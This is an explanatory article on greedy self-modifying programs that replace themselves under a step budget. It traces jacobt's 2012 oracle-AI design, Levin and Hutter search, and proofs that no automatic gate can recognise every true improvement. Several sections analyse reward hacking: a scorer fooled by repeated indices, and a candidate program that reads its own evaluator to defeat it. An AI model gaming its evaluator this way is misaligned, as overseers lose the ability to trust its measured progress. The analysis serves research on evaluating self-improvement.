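# Greedy self-modifying programs that rewrite their own code under a step budget

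## How a program can rewrite itself under a step limit

A greedy self-modifying program searches for a better version of itself within a limited number of computation steps, called the step budget, and the first version that scores higher on a test replaces it. The current version, the incumbent, uses its step budget to write a proposed replacement, the candidate. A fixed procedure, the scorer, then runs both programs on a set of test problems and gives each a score. If the candidate scores higher, it becomes the incumbent and starts searching for its own replacement. Otherwise, the incumbent tries again.

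In computer science, a greedy method takes any immediate gain without considering the choice's later effects. This loop is greedy because it replaces the current program whenever a candidate scores higher, however small the margin.

The idea that a machine could improve its own ability to improve itself goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. It remained only an idea for decades, but is now common engineering practice. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, 74% of them published in 2026. These systems are usually built around a large language model, which makes them hard to inspect. A self-improvement loop doesn't need a language model, though, and a short Python program from 2012 shows nearly all of how one works.

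### Programs as text, and an interpreter that counts

The loop works because a program's source code is a string of characters, which another program can read, write or run. When the problem is to find a string that does well on a certain test, the answer can therefore be a program.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that one can write a program with access to its own source code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this theorem to formalize the self-modification loop, in which a program reads its own source, simulates it for at most T steps, evaluates the result, modifies the source and outputs the successor.

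The limit T is needed because a candidate may never stop, and a scorer that waited for each candidate to finish would eventually wait forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. The scorer therefore uses an interpreter, a program that executes another program's text instruction by instruction. The interpreter counts the steps and stops the candidate when the count reaches T, whether or not it would have finished later.

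Interpreters of this kind are in everyday use. One example is Wasmtime, which runs programs in the WebAssembly format. Its manual page *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two ways to stop a program that runs too long. The first gives the program a quantity of "fuel" that execution uses up. The same program with the same fuel stops at the same place every time, barring some other source of randomness, but counting the fuel slows execution. The second uses a clock, which slows execution less, but a program that finishes on one run may hit the limit on the next. This difference matters for a self-modifying loop because a clock limit can change a deterministic program's score from run to run even when its code stays the same.

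### The 2012 design, function by function

The user jacobt posted *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, on 26 February 2012, according to the site's *Oracle AI* index page. An oracle AI only answers questions and cannot act in the world. The author thought the design was safe because a program selected only for immediate gains has no use for long plans, but several commenters disputed this. The post reports no experiments. It leaves the first incumbent for human programmers to write, which jacobt calls a really hard problem, and gives code for the rest of the loop.

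The first function is the step-limited interpreter. It takes a program's source, an input and a maximum number of steps, and runs the program in an isolated environment. If the program finishes within the limit, the function returns the output and the number of steps used. In the post's example, a program that adds 5 to its input is given 4, and the function returns 9 and a step count of 3. For a program that loops forever, with a limit of 1,000 steps, the function returns `None`.

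A problem, in this design, has two parts. One is the source code of an answer scorer, which takes an answer and returns a number from 0 to 1. The other is a penalty rate, the price of each computation step. The post's example is the subset-sum problem: given the list 4, 5, −3, −5, −6, 9, find numbers in it that add up to zero. An answer names positions in the list, counting from 0, and scores 1 if the numbers there sum to zero and 0 if they do not. (The post's sample answer, positions 0, 1, 3 and 4, contains a slip, since those numbers add up to −2. Positions 0, 1, 2 and 4 work: 4 + 5 − 3 − 6 = 0.)

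The function `problem_score` runs a program on a problem and combines the quality of the answer with the time it took. If *q* is the number from the answer scorer, *r* the penalty rate and *t* the number of steps, the score is

$$s = \max(0,\; q - r\,t)$$

and the interpreter cuts the program off at 1/*r* steps. The post's sample rate is 0.000001, so the cut-off comes at 1,000,000 steps. A correct answer after 200,000 steps scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An answer of quality 0.9 after 50,000 steps scores 0.85, so a slightly worse answer can win by coming sooner. The cut-off takes nothing away from anyone, because after a million steps the penalty would have eaten the whole score anyway.

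Trying every combination works well on the short list, which has only 63 non-empty subsets. A list of 20 numbers has 1,048,575, so checking them all would exceed the million-step limit even at one step per subset. A program that solves many kinds of problem within that limit needs a more efficient method.

Next comes the scorer for whole programs, `optimizer_score`. It adds up a program's scores on all the training problems, subtracts a penalty for the program's length after compression, and divides by the number of problems. With *N* problems, a length of *L* units and a penalty of *c* per unit,

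$$S = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N - c\,L}{N}\right)$$

The length penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, which means doing well on the training problems but not on new ones. Without the penalty, as jacobt points out, the best program would store the best known human answers to the training problems and print them.

The post's sample value for *c* is 0.1, so a program of 1,000 compressed units loses 100 points. That is the most any program can earn on 100 training problems before the penalty, so every program of that length or more scores 0, however good it is. The post doesn't specify the unit, but its overview uses bits, and 1,000 bits is 125 bytes, enough for a few lines of code. The first incumbent, which is supposed to be a very good human-written program, would therefore almost certainly start at 0.

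Suppose the human-written program solves all 100 problems in negligible time but is 1,001 units long. Its score is 0. A candidate of 200 units that solves only 21 of the problems earns 21 points and loses 20 for its length, which leaves 1 point out of 100, a score of 0.01. The greedy rule would then replace the better program with this candidate. An accepted change that makes the program worse is a regression, and a badly chosen constant alone would cause this one.

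Someone therefore has to tune the penalty before the loop can start. Because the code subtracts the penalty before dividing by the number of problems, the effect of a given *c* depends on how many problems there are. With 10,000 training problems, the same 0.1 would let a program reach 100,000 units before the penalty cancelled out a perfect score. The constant also affects whether memorising answers raises the score. At 0.1 per unit, ten units of program subtract as much as one perfectly solved problem adds, so storing an answer helps whenever it takes up fewer than ten units. jacobt suggests finding a good value in pilot trials, by testing programs on problems withheld from training, but admits to not knowing whether a good balance exists.

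The last component is the self-optimization thread. It puts the source code of `optimizer_score` into a problem of the standard form, with its own penalty rate, and gives that problem to the incumbent. The solution is a program that could succeed the incumbent. If the incumbent returns a candidate in time, the thread scores both programs and replaces the incumbent if the candidate's score is strictly higher. This single comparison is the design's gate, the general term for a procedure that accepts or rejects candidates.

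The thread halves the penalty rate after each failed round, which doubles the step limit for the next attempt, and resets the rate to its starting value after a success. For example, an incumbent with a score of 0.500 might return nothing in its first round of 1,000,000 steps. In the second round it has 2,000,000 steps and returns a candidate that scores 0.490, which the gate rejects. In the third it has 4,000,000 steps and returns a candidate that scores 0.501. This candidate replaces the incumbent and starts its own search with a limit of 1,000,000 steps. Ten failures in a row would raise the limit to 1,024,000,000 steps.

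The growing limit matters because testing a program takes far more steps than running it once. A candidate that needs 200,000 steps on each of 100 problems takes 20 million steps to score. The incumbent cannot run even one such test within its budget until five failures have raised the limit to 32 million. Before that, it has to try candidates on a few of the problems, or work out from the scorer's source code what a good program would look like. The thread's comparison at the end of a round does not count against the incumbent's budget. The gate compares only the two scores, so a slow search does not put the candidate at a disadvantage.

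Only the incumbent changes. The training problems, the scorer and the thread stay as the humans wrote them, and jacobt names this as the limit on what the system can do to itself. Humans may write candidates too, but these have to pass the same test. The author calls the system greedy because it looks for even the slightest improvement, adopts it and looks for the next, "without any foresight". The author doesn't say how much this limits the system, only that there seems to be no reason why greedy steps should be insufficient.

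The incumbent also has no access to its own source code, so it has to derive each successor from scratch from the scorer's text. jacobt mentions building on existing answers as a possible extension, and nearly all the later systems do this.

### Measured score and true score

The measured score is the number the scorer returns. The true score is how well the program does what its designers want, and it may be impossible to compute. The greedy rule uses only the measured score.

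Even the post's small subset-sum example has a flaw in its scorer, which adds up the numbers at the positions in the answer but never checks whether a position occurs more than once. The answer "2,2,2,5" takes −3 three times and 9 once. It sums to zero and earns full marks, although the list contains −3 only once. A program that learned to give such answers would get a higher measured score without being any better at the subset-sum problem. This is usually called reward hacking. jacobt also discusses an odder case, in which the scorer malfunctions after a certain pattern of memory accesses.

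Even a faultless scorer measures performance only on the problems it contains. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) uses one symbol for a program's average result on a sample of training tasks and another for its expected result over all the tasks the sample came from. The loop can compute the sample average, but its designers care about the expected result. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) likewise separates a proxy from a true score, J, and its impossibility results hold even for a gate designed to track J exactly.

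In the 2012 design, the thread passes the scorer's source code to the incumbent. That code includes the training problems, so the incumbent can read all of them while it writes the candidate that will be scored on them. Only the length penalty discourages copying the answers into the candidate.

Newer systems hide the problems used to judge changes. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) accept or reject each change to a model based on 500 mathematics problems whose text the model never sees, and they keep another 500 that play no part in the decision. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 73.95% to 76.45% on the deciding set (2.50 points) and from 76.30% to 77.75% on the other set (1.45 points). The improvement was therefore probably real, but smaller than the result on the deciding set suggests. Choosing changes by their results on one set tends to inflate the gain on that set,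 though with 500 problems chance could also produce such a gap.

### Editing the scaffold and editing the model

In the 2012 design, the incumbent is a single piece of code, and the loop may replace all of it. Today's AI agents have two different parts. One is the language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. A person can learn very little by reading them. The other is the ordinary code around the model, called the scaffold or, by many authors, the harness. Chen and colleagues count as harness everything that turns a model into an agent: instructions to the model, definitions of the tools it can use, memory stores, the code that organises the work, and the rules for when to stop. All of this is text that a person can read and an agent can edit.

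*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) starts from a tiny scaffold that consists of an instruction to the model and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. A candidate is a diff, a list of lines to remove and lines to put in their place, and the scorer is the automatic checker of a programming benchmark. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the starting scaffold solved 81.2% of 100 problems not used in the search. The scaffolds that the best search method returned solved 87.0% on average over twelve runs, with no change to the model.

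In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands do more, but changing the workshop doesn't make them more skilful. By this analogy, edits to the scaffold can keep improving results for some time, but the model limits how far they can improve. The argument assumes this limit exists. They have proposed an experiment that would hold the model fixed and add to the scaffold piece by piece, but they have not run it.

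STOP is the closest descendant of jacobt's code among the early language-model systems. Its first program asks a language model for improved versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores best. Zelikman and colleagues then gave that program its own source code to improve, which supplies the incremental step that the 2012 design lacked. Average results on fresh test problems rose over the first rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. Zelikman and colleagues write that this is "not full recursive self-improvement", since the language model itself doesn't change.

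A self-modification loop can also change a model's weights. In Zhang and Li's experiment, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen wrote small programs that changed its own weights directly, without the usual training procedure. A typical program compared one layer's activity on problems the model got wrong with its activity on problems it got right, then removed the difference from that layer's output. Under the greedy rule, the best of eight candidates in each round replaced the incumbent if it scored higher by any margin. One accepted edit gained 0.10 points, which is two more correct answers out of 2,000. Each accepted edit changed the model that wrote the next one. Most agents called "self-improving" still edit their scaffolds rather than their weights.

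In the usual present-day version of the loop, a language model proposes edits to a scaffold and a benchmark scores them. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran one such system, AIDE², for eight days. The step budget was a fixed sum of money per task, and a rewrite replaced the current version only if it scored higher on AI research tasks. Seven of 99 proposals were accepted, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that human engineers had developed over two years. That human-built agent also wrote the proposals, so the current version was not yet proposing its own replacement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of earlier versions, the coding agents rewrite their own code.

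## What the step limit and the greedy rule guarantee by themselves

Some properties of the loop hold for any incumbent, however bad. They require only that the scorer always return the same number for the same program text. A step-counting interpreter does this for deterministic code. A scorer that runs a language model often returns a slightly different number each time, and the guarantees then fail.

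### A score that cannot fall

The code in *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* uses a strict ">", so the gate accepts a new program only if its measured score is higher than the incumbent's. Each incumbent in the sequence p₀, p₁, p₂, … therefore has a higher measured score than the one before. A replaced version can't return later, because it would have to score higher than itself. A gate that accepted ties could swap two programs with equal scores back and forth forever.

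The loop can also accept only a limited number of changes, however long it runs. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and any two different scores differ by at least *e*. Each accepted change raises the score by at least *e*, so the loop can accept at most 1/*e* changes. On *n* pass-or-fail tasks, the smallest difference is 1/*n*, so the limit is *n* changes. An agent that starts by passing 60 of 100 tests can be replaced at most 40 times.

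The limit is much looser for the 2012 design, because its score also counts computation time. With 100 training problems graded right or wrong and the post's sample penalty of 0.000001 per step, a candidate that saves one step on one problem raises the average score by 0.00000001, and the gate accepts it. The loop could make up to 100 million such changes, nearly all too small to matter.

These guarantees don't ensure that the loop will find any improvement. An incumbent that returns an empty string in every round satisfies them all, because its score stays the same and so never falls. The thread also has no stopping rule. It keeps doubling the step limit after the last accepted change, and an observer can't tell from the failures alone whether the loop has finished improving or just needs longer.

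### What doubling the limit costs

The incumbent starts from scratch in every round, so the work of a failed round is lost. This looks wasteful, but the waste is limited. Suppose that the incumbent needs *W* steps to find an improvement, that the first limit *B* is too small, and that the limit is first large enough after *k* doublings. The limit before that was less than *W*, so the last one is less than 2*W*. All the limits together come to

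$$B + 2B + 4B + \dots + 2^k B \;<\; 2 \cdot 2^k B \;<\; 4W$$

For example, if the incumbent needs 4.1 million steps, the rounds with limits of 1, 2 and 4 million steps fail and the round with a limit of 8 million succeeds. The limits add up to 15 million steps, about 3.7 times 4.1 million. If the incumbent returns its candidate as soon as it has one, the last round takes only 4.1 million steps and the factor stays below 3.

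Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues (2026) study a general form of this problem in *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding*. A player makes rising bids until one reaches a hidden threshold, and pays for all of them. If each bid is *a* times the one before, the total can approach *a*²/(*a* − 1) times the threshold. This factor is 4 for *a* = 2, and 4.5 for both *a* = 1.5 and *a* = 3. Chrobak, Kenyon and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Medians via Online Bidding* that no deterministic schedule can guarantee a factor below 4. Starting from a random point and multiplying each bid by the mathematical constant *e* ≈ 2.718 lowers the expected total to 2.718 times the threshold.

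A forecast of the threshold helps more. According to the formula of Degryse and colleagues, one randomised schedule uses, on average, about 1.44 times the threshold in steps when the forecast is right and at most about 2.89 times when it is wrong. The 2012 loop makes no forecast, although the time the last improvement took might help predict how long the next will take.

The factor of 4 applies only if time is all the incumbent lacks. A deterministic incumbent might ignore the penalty rate in its input, run for 300,000 steps, and return a candidate that the gate rejects. It would then return the same candidate in every later round, however high the limit went. The design doesn't give the incumbent a record of failed candidates, or even the score it has to beat. To benefit from a higher limit, a program would have to work out the limit from the penalty rate, search until its steps had almost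 run out, and return the best candidate found so far.

*W* also includes the steps the incumbent spends testing candidates. In the worst case, a candidate uses the full million steps on each of 100 problems, so one test takes 100 million steps. The incumbent may then fail seven times, using up to 127 million steps, before its budget is large enough for a full test. To compare ten such candidates, the budget must double ten times.

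### Levin's universal search

The doubling argument works only if the incumbent can find an improvement. Leonid Levin's 1973 paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* states a theorem that removes this condition for any problem whose answers are easy to check. One fixed algorithm solves such a problem as fast as any other algorithm could, up to a constant factor and a small additive term. According to Levin's *Hardness of Search Problems*, Andrey Kolmogorov thought the result too abstract and straightforward to publish, and agreed to support it only if Levin added another result, which became one of the founding results on NP-completeness.

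*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, explains the idea behind Levin's search with two algorithms. If nobody knows which is faster, running both at half speed and stopping when either succeeds takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's search does the same with all possible programs. Since there are infinitely many, they can't have equal shares of the time, so a program of *l* bits gets a share of 2^−*l*. In an encoding where no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1.

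In practice the search runs in phases. With a total limit *T*, it runs each program for at most its share of *T*, including the time to check its answer, and then it doubles *T*. A program of *l* bits that needs *t* steps for both succeeds once *T* reaches 2^*l* · *t*. By the same arithmetic as before, the whole search takes less than

$$4 \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t$$

steps. The check is essential, because most programs print nonsense. If no correct answer exists, the search never stops, as Chen and Flum, in *On Optimal Inverters*, point out in their proof of the theorem.

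The factor 2^*l* doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so it counts as a constant in the theorem. For a program of only 10 bytes, or 80 bits, it is 2^80, which is about 10^24. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take 38 million years. A search for better versions of a program would need this number multiplied by the steps it takes to test each candidate, up to 100 million in the example above.

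A cleverer way of dividing the time probably can't fix this. In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) shows that the slowdown can't grow only polynomially with the length of the program, for instance as its square, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quickly solvable. The proof relies on the fact that for any hard logic puzzle with a solution, a program with that solution written into it is short and runs fast. A universal search with only a polynomial slowdown would find this program quickly, and so would solve every such puzzle quickly.

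### Hutter's algorithm and the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

The theorem in Hutter (2002), *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, nearly justifies the title. Hutter's algorithm starts from a program that computes the right answers, perhaps slowly. It uses 10% of its time to search all possible proofs for ones showing that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time. It uses another 10% to calculate these time limits for the current input. The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit found so far, for 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, until it finishes.

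For any program *p* with such a proof, the total time on an input *x* is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here *t_p*(*x*) is the proven time limit for *p*, and time_{*t_p*}(*x*) is the time needed to calculate that limit. The numbers *c_p* and *d_p* depend on *p* but not on the input. In Hutter's example, if there is a method for multiplying matrices much faster than any now known, and a proof that it works, the algorithm multiplies large enough matrices at least about a fifth as fast as that method.

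The exponential running time has moved into the constants. The additive constant *c_p* contains the factor 40 · 2^(*m*+1), where *m* is the length of the proof in bits. Even for a very short proof of 100 bits, this is about 10^32 steps, which would take more than 200,000 times the age of the universe at a billion steps per second. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous". The algorithm needs to take these steps only once if it remembers where it stopped in the list of proofs, but even that is infeasible. Trevisan's argument also applies here. If the additive term grew only polynomially with the lengths of the program and its proof, P would equal NP.

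Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a more practical solver, OOPS, which works through a sequence of tasks and stores each successful program permanently. Later programs can call the stored ones, or copy and edit them. For each new task, OOPS spends half its search time on extensions of the latest successful program and half on fresh programs. To find a program of probability *P* that runs for *k* steps, it needs at most 8*k*/*P* steps, apart from hardware overhead. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2, which come from splitting the time in half, doubling the limits and undoing the effects of failed programs.

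A useful program can still have a tiny *P*, which makes 8*k*/*P* as impractical a bound as Levin's. Earlier solutions help only if they make the next one more probable. Schmidhuber tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with thirty disks takes more than a billion moves, but a short recursive program can generate all of them.

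OOPS failed to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks within a week. Schmidhuber then started it on an easier task, writing a row of 1s followed by an equal number of 2s. It found a general program for that task in about 0.3 days and a general Hanoi program within about three more days. The Hanoi program began with three instructions that raised the probability of the instructions used in the earlier solution. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster.

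The run took four days and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs, which executed fewer than four instructions each on average. Most bad programs therefore used far less computation than in the worst case. However, Schmidhuber had chosen the easier task and raised the probability of some useful instructions by hand, and the final program had only ten instructions.

Schmidhuber also estimated the physical limits of the method. A computer with the mass of the sun might find 200 bits of new program in a minute, if the program ran for 10^20 steps. Finding 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, would not be possible for centuries.

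### Does brute force find every better version?

In the comments under the 2012 post, jacobt claimed that if a better program exists, the incumbent "will eventually find it, at least through brute force search". A critic replied that a program typing random characters would also write an AI eventually, but not before the heat death of the universe. Given the numbers above, the critic was right about the time, but the claim also has a logical gap that unlimited time would not fix.

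Suppose the first incumbent does contain an exhaustive search as a fallback, which tries every possible program in order of length until its steps have almost run out, then returns the best. As the limit doubles, this fallback will reach a program with a higher score, if one exists. The gate accepts that program as the new incumbent. The next search then depends entirely on what the new incumbent does, and the scoring rule doesn't require it to contain an exhaustive search.

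The greedy rule may even favour removing the exhaustive-search fallback. Within the million steps allowed for a training problem, exhaustive search rarely solves anything that better methods don't, but it adds to the program's length. At the post's sample penalty with 100 problems, each unit of length lowers the score by 0.001. If the fallback takes 20 units and solves no training problems, an otherwise identical program without it scores 0.02 higher. That program is also shorter, so the exhaustive search reaches it before any program as long as the incumbent.

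A faster specialist could end the search in the same way. Suppose the incumbent is a general searcher, 150 units long, that solves 60 of the 100 training problems in 200,000 steps each. It earns 0.8 points on each, 48 in total, then loses 15 points for its length and scores 0.33. A candidate with built-in methods for those 60 problems might solve them in 100,000 steps each with 120 units of code. It earns 54 points, loses 12 and scores 0.42. For any other kind of problem, including the task of writing its own successor, it returns an empty string.

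The gate accepts the specialist, and the loop never improves again. The step limit keeps doubling, but the specialist returns an empty string every time. It has replaced the general searcher, which might have found better programs. Only people could restart the process, by submitting candidates themselves, which the design allows. All the guarantees about the measured score still hold.

jacobt suggests including some program-writing tasks among the training problems, which would make it harder for a specialist like this to win. But such tasks reward a program for finding good answers quickly, and a program can do that well without ever trying every possibility. Whether a higher score makes a program better at improving itself is a question for experiments.

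*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by niplav, describes a small simulation that assumes better programs search more widely. Each program is a point on a grid, with a number for its quality. The current program searches a cube around itself and moves to the best point in it. The cube grows with the program's quality and with resources, which increase by 0.1% per round, so a stuck program gradually searches farther. In nine of 14 runs, quality made at least one sudden jump after the first round. niplav later wrote that they no longer endorsed the post that much. The simulation can't support jacobt's claim, because it builds in the link between quality and wider search.

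A simple way to close the gap is to keep the exhaustive search outside the part that the loop can replace. OOPS does this. Its outer search never changes, and half its time always remains for fresh programs. The 2012 thread could likewise give half its steps to a fixed universal search and half to the incumbent, which would slow the incumbent by a factor of 2.

With this change, the limit on accepted changes gives a much stronger guarantee, that the last incumbent has the highest measured score any program can reach. The loop can accept only finitely many changes, and after the last one the fixed search would still find any program with a higher score. At the post's sample settings with 100 problems, if length is counted in bits, only programs shorter than 1,000 bits after compression can score above zero. There are fewer than 2^1000 of them, so the search is finite, but far too long to finish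 in practice.

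## Why no automatic check can recognise every real improvement

A program with the highest possible measured score may still be worse, by its designers' standards, than one the gate rejected. Judging candidates by their true score would prevent this, but Brian Moser and four colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can judge every candidate this way if programs may run for any length of time. With time limits, a perfect gate is possible, but its judgments are guaranteed correct only for what programs do within those limits.

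### Sound gates and complete gates

In this model a program is any file a computer can run, including a language model's weights together with the code around them. The incumbent is *p*, the candidate is *q*, and their true scores are *J*(*p*) and *J*(*q*). The gate is a procedure *V* that reads both programs and returns 1 to accept *q* or 0 to reject it. *V* must always finish, even if *J* is impossible to compute.

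A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is:

$$\text{sound:}\quad V(p,q)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; J(q)>J(p)$$

$$\text{complete:}\quad J(q)>J(p) \;\Rightarrow\; V(p,q)=1$$

It is easy to make a gate sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything, but hard to make it both. An unsound gate lets regressions through, while an incomplete one can reject a better program and leave the loop stuck.

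The gate in jacobt's 2012 design can accept a program that doesn't improve the true score, for example by counting subset-sum answers that use the same number several times. It can also miss a real improvement, because it would reject a program that solved every problem correctly but always slightly after the cut-off.

### How a program can use its own text

The impossibility proof requires a candidate that passes its own source code to the gate. It isn't obvious that such a program can exist, because a program can't simply contain a full quoted copy of itself. That copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

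The solution is to store a template with a gap in it, then fill the gap with the template itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a one-line Python example. Slightly shortened, it reads:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part in quotation marks is the template. The last command prints the template, replacing `%r` with the quoted template and `%%` with a single `%`. The output is identical to the line of code.

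A program that can rebuild its own text can print it, measure it, run it, or give it to another program as input. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can perform any computation on its own text. In the lecture notes *Recursion Theorem*, Hadzilacos (2025) explains this result using an imaginary instruction, GetSelf, which supplies the code of the program that contains it. Programmers can write as if this instruction existed, because for every program that uses it, some ordinary program does the same job without it. The first example in the notes computes the factorial of *x* by running its own code on *x* − 1 and multiplying the result by *x*.

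Formally, let *f* be any procedure that turns each program text into another program text and always finishes. Then there is a program *e* for which

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

where φ*ₑ* is the function from inputs to outputs that *e* computes. To get the effect of GetSelf, let *f*(*e*) be a program that does the desired job and uses the text *e* wherever the job calls for its own code. The theorem then supplies an *e* that does this job with its own text.

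The programs *e* and *f*(*e*) behave alike, but their texts may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* illustrates this with a numbered list of all programs and a procedure that replaces each program with the next one on the list. The procedure changes every program's text, but at least one program must compute the same function as its replacement.

### Bad if accepted, good if rejected

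Moser and colleagues use a very simple score in their first theorem. A program's true score is 1 if it halts on input 0 and prints 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone has a gate *V* that always finishes and is both sound and complete for this score. Let the incumbent *p* be a program that just prints 0, so *J*(*p*) = 0. The candidate *q* is the following program:

```
me = GetSelf()
if V(p, me) == 1:
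    print(0)
else:
    print(1)
```

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* prints 0 and its true score is 0, no better than the incumbent's, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* prints 1 and its true score is 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement and is not complete. The gate must either accept or reject *q*, so no gate can be both sound and complete.

Repairing the gate to handle *q* correctly produces a new procedure, which fails in the same way on a new *q* that calls it. Moser and colleagues have also written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

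Suppose *V* is an ordinary gate that runs the candidate on the input 0 and accepts it if it prints 1. But *q* begins by running *V*, which runs *q*, which runs *V* again, and no program in the chain ever prints anything. To finish, the gate needs a cut-off, say at a million steps. It then stops *q* while *q* is still running its own copy of the gate, and rejects it. Outside the gate, *q* has no cut-off, so its copy of the gate reaches the same rejection after a little over a million steps and *q* prints 1, which makes it an improvement that the gate missed.

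The argument also works for other scores, provided they depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, and rate some behaviour higher than another. The candidate then imitates the worse behaviour if the gate accepts the candidate, and the better one if the gate rejects it. A success rate on some kind of task meets both conditions, as does the expected reward in a simulated environment. jacobt's measured score fails the first condition because it also depends on a program's length and running time. The gate in the 2012 design computes that score exactly.

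The theorem also holds for a group of AI agents in which one proposes changes, another reviews them and a third applies them, provided that replacing the proposing agent can turn failure into success. This is because a single program can simulate all three agents.

### How close this is to Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it always returns an output or whether it adds numbers correctly. Unless every program has the property or none does, no procedure that always finishes can decide for every program whether it has it. (Properties of the text alone, such as whether it contains the word "while", are easy to check.)

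Once the incumbent is fixed, being better than it is a property of the candidate's behaviour. Some programs have this property and others don't, so Rice's theorem already rules out a gate that is both sound and complete. Moser and colleagues admit that their first theorem is close to a restatement of this result. They claim to add a concrete candidate on which the gate fails, an extension from judging candidates to searching for them, and a way to recover the guarantees.

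The concrete candidate, *q*, is essentially a program that Hadzilacos already uses to prove Rice's theorem. That program obtains its own code, runs the supposed decision procedure on it and then does the opposite. Moser and colleagues add the observation that, in a self-improvement loop, *q* represents a program that uses its evaluator to defeat that evaluator, which is the extreme case of reward hacking.

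Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) had already used Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard for its behaviour. They concluded that developers should build guarantees into a model's architecture, including a guarantee that it always halts, instead of judging arbitrary models afterwards.

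### Searching for one improvement

A self-improvement loop needs only one real improvement per round, not a correct verdict on every candidate. In the general case, finding that one improvement is just as impossible as judging every candidate correctly, although it sounds much easier because the loop could skip thousands of candidates that are too hard to judge.

The second theorem concerns a searcher, a procedure that receives the incumbent and the code of a generator, which produces an endless list of candidates. The searcher must always finish and return either a candidate from the list or "none found". Soundness again means that any candidate it returns is a real improvement. The other requirement, which is weaker than completeness, is that the searcher must return a candidate if the list contains any improvement.

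Moser and colleagues construct a generator that lists candidate programs. The first candidate runs the searcher on this same generator, then prints 0 if the searcher picks that candidate and 1 if it doesn't. Every other candidate is a copy of the incumbent. If the searcher picks the first candidate, that candidate is no improvement on the incumbent. Otherwise, the first candidate is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has missed it.

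A shorter argument explains why searching for an improvement is no easier than recognising one. Any candidate can be put first on a list whose other entries are all copies of the incumbent. The incumbent is not better than itself, so only the candidate can be an improvement. A correct searcher would return the candidate if it is an improvement and "none found" if it isn't. It would therefore be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out. Moser and colleagues point out that Rice's theorem is about deciding, not finding, but this argument shows that their second theorem is only one step away from Rice's theorem.

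The hard part is knowing when to stop searching. With the simple score above and an incumbent that prints 0, a searcher could run all the candidates side by side, a few steps of each at a time, and return the first one that prints 1. It would find an improvement if the list contained one, but would otherwise run forever.

### Random, hidden and changing gates

The candidate *q* works because it can compute the gate's verdict in advance, so one might hope to defeat it by making the gate unpredictable.

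No gate that flips coins can give the right verdict with a probability of at least 2/3 for every pair of programs. Suppose one could, and that it flips ten coins. An ordinary program without coins could run the gate once with each of the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails and go by the majority. At least two thirds of the sequences lead to the right verdict, so the majority would always be right. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out. Every extra coin doubles the number of runs, but the theorem applies to slow gates as well as fast ones.

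Hiding the gate's code helps in practice, because a proposer that can't read the gate can't write *q* on purpose. But *q* exists whether or not anyone finds it, so the guarantee is still false. Moser and colleagues therefore describe hiding as a defence against a particular attacker. This defence also weakens over time, since every verdict and reviewer's comment that reaches the proposer makes the next verdict easier to predict. Withholding all this feedback would prevent that, but then the incumbent couldn't learn from rejected candidates.

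A gate can also change over time, for example by becoming stricter after each accepted candidate. At any given moment, its rule is still fixed and fails on some candidate, so changing the rule only changes which candidate that is.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that relies on a person's judgement, because that judgement is not the kind of procedure they cover. This leaves open whether people can recognise improvements better than a program can.

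### What time limits restore

Both guarantees hold again once the gate works within limits. The third theorem uses a limit of *T* steps for each test, a limit on the number of proposals, and a limit on the steps the generator may spend writing each one. The last limit is necessary because the generator could otherwise run forever on its first proposal, and the searcher would never finish.

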